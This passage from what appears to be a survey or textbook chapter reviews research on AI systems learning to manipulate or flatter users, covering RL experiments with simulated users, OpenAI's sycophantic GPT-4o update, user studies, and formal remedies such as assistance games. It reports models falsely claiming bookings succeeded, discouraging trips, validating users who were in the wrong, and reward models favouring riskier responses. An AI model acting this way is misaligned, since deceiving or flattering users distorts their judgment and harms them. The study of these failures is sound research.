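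Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in therapy conversations fell only a little. The model did better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the fix worked.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In booking assistance, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In therapy conversations and political questions, filtering removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful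 behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. They may reward manipulation too readily, since simulated customers tend to be easier to please than real ones. Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter even if only a small minority of real users behave like the gameable simulated users.

A more important limit is that conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to 10 exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further. The experiments are therefore better evidence that models exploit users' existing weaknesses than that models gradually change what users want.

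### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

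Developers train such models on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also reports that in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

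OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive user data. User approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

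The case supports the concern that ratings from real users can favor agreeable answers. It does not isolate the ratings' effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also did not report whether the update changed what users believed or did afterwards.

### Effects on people's judgment

Experiments with people have since measured some of these effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. For a set of posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models told the writer that he or she was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

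The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of an AI model. On 7-point scales, people who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, gave similar results.

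So the same behavior changed people's judgment and improved their ratings of the model. Unlike soothing in the diet example, it did not lower ratings at first, so even an agent that maximized only its next reward would have an incentive to do it. But Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions right after one conversation, and what people later did may have been different.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with these results but cannot establish causation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They and their colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem,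 a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores responses for use in training. It sometimes gave the riskier response a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to score helpful, honest and harmless responses higher.

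The study mostly measures risk rather than harm, because the researchers could not observe users' lives outside the conversations. The exceptions include users who sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it. One wrote that "it wasn't me". In the rated conversations, risky cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect a change in who chose to give ratings.

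### Which preferences should count

In the diet example, one could object that the unworried user really is satisfied. Whether the assistant has done anything wrong depends on whether the user's earlier or later preferences should count.

Carroll and colleagues study this question with a dynamic reward MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a variable θ, which covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including their beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the agent's action can change θ through the transition function

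T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the diet example, θ is either worried or unworried. Constant coaching is worth 6 and constant soothing 3 by the worried user's standards, but coaching is worth 2 and soothing 9 by the unworried user's. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Adding θ to the state gives correct predictions, just as adding a partner's memory did for partners with memory. But it does not settle which value of θ to use when evaluating a given week, and there are at least three natural choices.

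| Standards used to judge each week | Best policy if the user starts out worried | Best policy if the user starts out unworried |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at that time | Soothe | Soothe |
| The user's at the end | Soothe | Soothe |
| The user's at the start | Coach | Soothe |

The argument for judging each moment by the standards a person holds at that moment is that the current self is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks in effect use this rule, and that it rewards them for turning users into people who click more.

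The argument for using people's final standards is that they often judge better in hindsight. But this rule gives an agent even more freedom to influence people, because it ignores everything they wanted earlier. In the diet example, soothing would be the best choice even if the assistant had only one week, because an unworried user would look back on that week and be satisfied with probability 0.9. Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training language models on human ratings is closest to this rule, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

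Judging the assistant by the user's initial standards seems to remove its incentive to change the user, because changing the user no longer changes the standards. But this can hold people to their old preferences. If the user started out unworried about their health and later began to care about it, the assistant would still soothe them.

An agent that judges outcomes by a person's initial standards may even change that person deliberately. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his initial wishes pushes him to become one, and keeps him one even after he comes to hate the life.

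A possible reply is that people have deeper values beneath their changing preferences, and that an AI system should serve those values. Sharma and colleagues, who take a view of this kind, define values as lasting principles that guide a person across situations, and hold that people have to discover them for themselves. On this view, even a well-meaning assistant can do harm by replacing a user's judgment with its own. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could reliably recover one true set of preferences, since people always give feedback in a particular state of mind.

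### Assistance games

An assistance game makes the person a player instead of part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a stochastic game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human also knows this distribution. The robot learns about θ by watching what the human does.

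Fern and colleagues had earlier modeled an assistant that also infers a hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this leaves out the person's incentive to teach. They illustrate this incentive with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

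Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, and making one of each earns 1. If the robot assumes that the human simply maximizes immediate reward, it infers from two staples that θ is probably well below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A robot that models the human as a fixed demonstrator will misread this behavior, because its own inferences give the human a reason to forgo immediate reward.

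The game is easier to solve than most games with hidden information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But real people will not follow a policy computed for them, so the two players still have to learn to coordinate.

An assistance game removes the reward for soothing the worried user, because the robot's reward depends on what the human wants, represented by a parameter θ, and not on whether they approve. The main objection is that this protection depends on assuming that θ never changes and that the human knows it from the start. To use the game in the diet example, a designer would first have to decide whether θ describes the worried or the unworried user, which is the question originally in dispute. *Corrigible Assistance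 in One Round* (2026) still uses a formulation in which the human knows the goal and both players know the initial probabilities.

People's choices may also be poor evidence of what they want. Suppose an exercise routine works on 40% of days, but a user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then perceives success on 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of days. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple model of learning, that this user makes choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user for whom the routine really works on 70% of days. An assistant that sees only their choices can only guess which kind of user it has.

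Another bias is discounting evidence against what one already believes. The assistant can test whether a user has this bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user would give up on the option, while a biased one would tend to keep choosing it. This test works in theory, but it requires the assistant to manipulate the user's experience.

Assistance games have also been hard to scale up. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people with different goals, each person may have a reason to mislead it about what they want.

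### Shorter horizons

Another remedy is to make the agent care less about the future. In the diet example with discount factor γ, soothing is better than coaching if

0.3 + 0.9γ / (1 − γ) > 0.6 / (1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ > 0.5. An assistant with a lower discount factor would coach a worried user, because an easily satisfied user in later weeks would not make up for the loss in the first week.

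Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for people whose preferences can change only once, when the reward at each step is based on the person's preferences at that step. If the agent can earn a higher average reward after changing the person's preferences than it can without changing them, then influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon.

The main objection to short horizons is that some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so an agent with a short horizon would use it and one with a long horizon might not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the sycophantic model after a single conversation, so a short horizon would not have removed the incentive for sycophancy. A short horizon also makes an agent less useful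 for tasks whose benefits take time to appear, such as teaching a difficult subject.

OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update on too much focus on short-term feedback, and announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but it could make the problem worse if flattery makes them easier to satisfy, as soothing does in the diet example.

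### Excluding reward gained through influence

Some proposals keep the long horizon but change how the agent's reward treats influence. One scores each week by the standards the user would have had without the assistant. If the user would have stayed worried, soothing earns only 0.3 every week, so the assistant coaches instead. A stricter approach allows only policies under which the user's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the assistant.

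Both approaches require estimating how the person would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe. They also carry over any flaws in those changes. For example, the man who wanted to be a poet would have kept his ambition without an assistant, so the first approach would still push him into a life he hates.

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant. This condition can be too strict to allow any help. Suppose that without an assistant, both the worried and the unworried user would be satisfied in half of all weeks. The worried user would consider the assistant at least as good as nothing only if it coached in at least 67% of weeks, and the unworried user only if it coached in at most 57%, so the only policy acceptable to both is to do nothing. If the users would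 be satisfied in only 40% of weeks without an assistant, both would accept coaching in half of all weeks.

The main objection to excluding influence is that changing people is often the purpose of the service. A mathematics tutor has taught its students nothing if they believe only what they would have believed without it. The definition that Sharma and colleagues use suggests one way to separate teaching from manipulation, by asking whether a person's beliefs become more accurate instead of whether they change. This test works for mathematics but helps less when an agent changes what someone wants.

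Carroll and colleagues use two examples with identical ratings to show that no general formula can settle such cases. In one, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates being shown them at −100 beforehand and at 100 once he believes them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energized.

The two examples have the same actions, transitions and rewards, so any rule based only on these must recommend the same policy for both. Many people would want the trainer to nudge the woman and the other system to leave the man alone. To get that result, a designer has to decide in advance which changes are legitimate. People could dispute even the trainer's nudge, since it overrides the woman's wish to be left alone.
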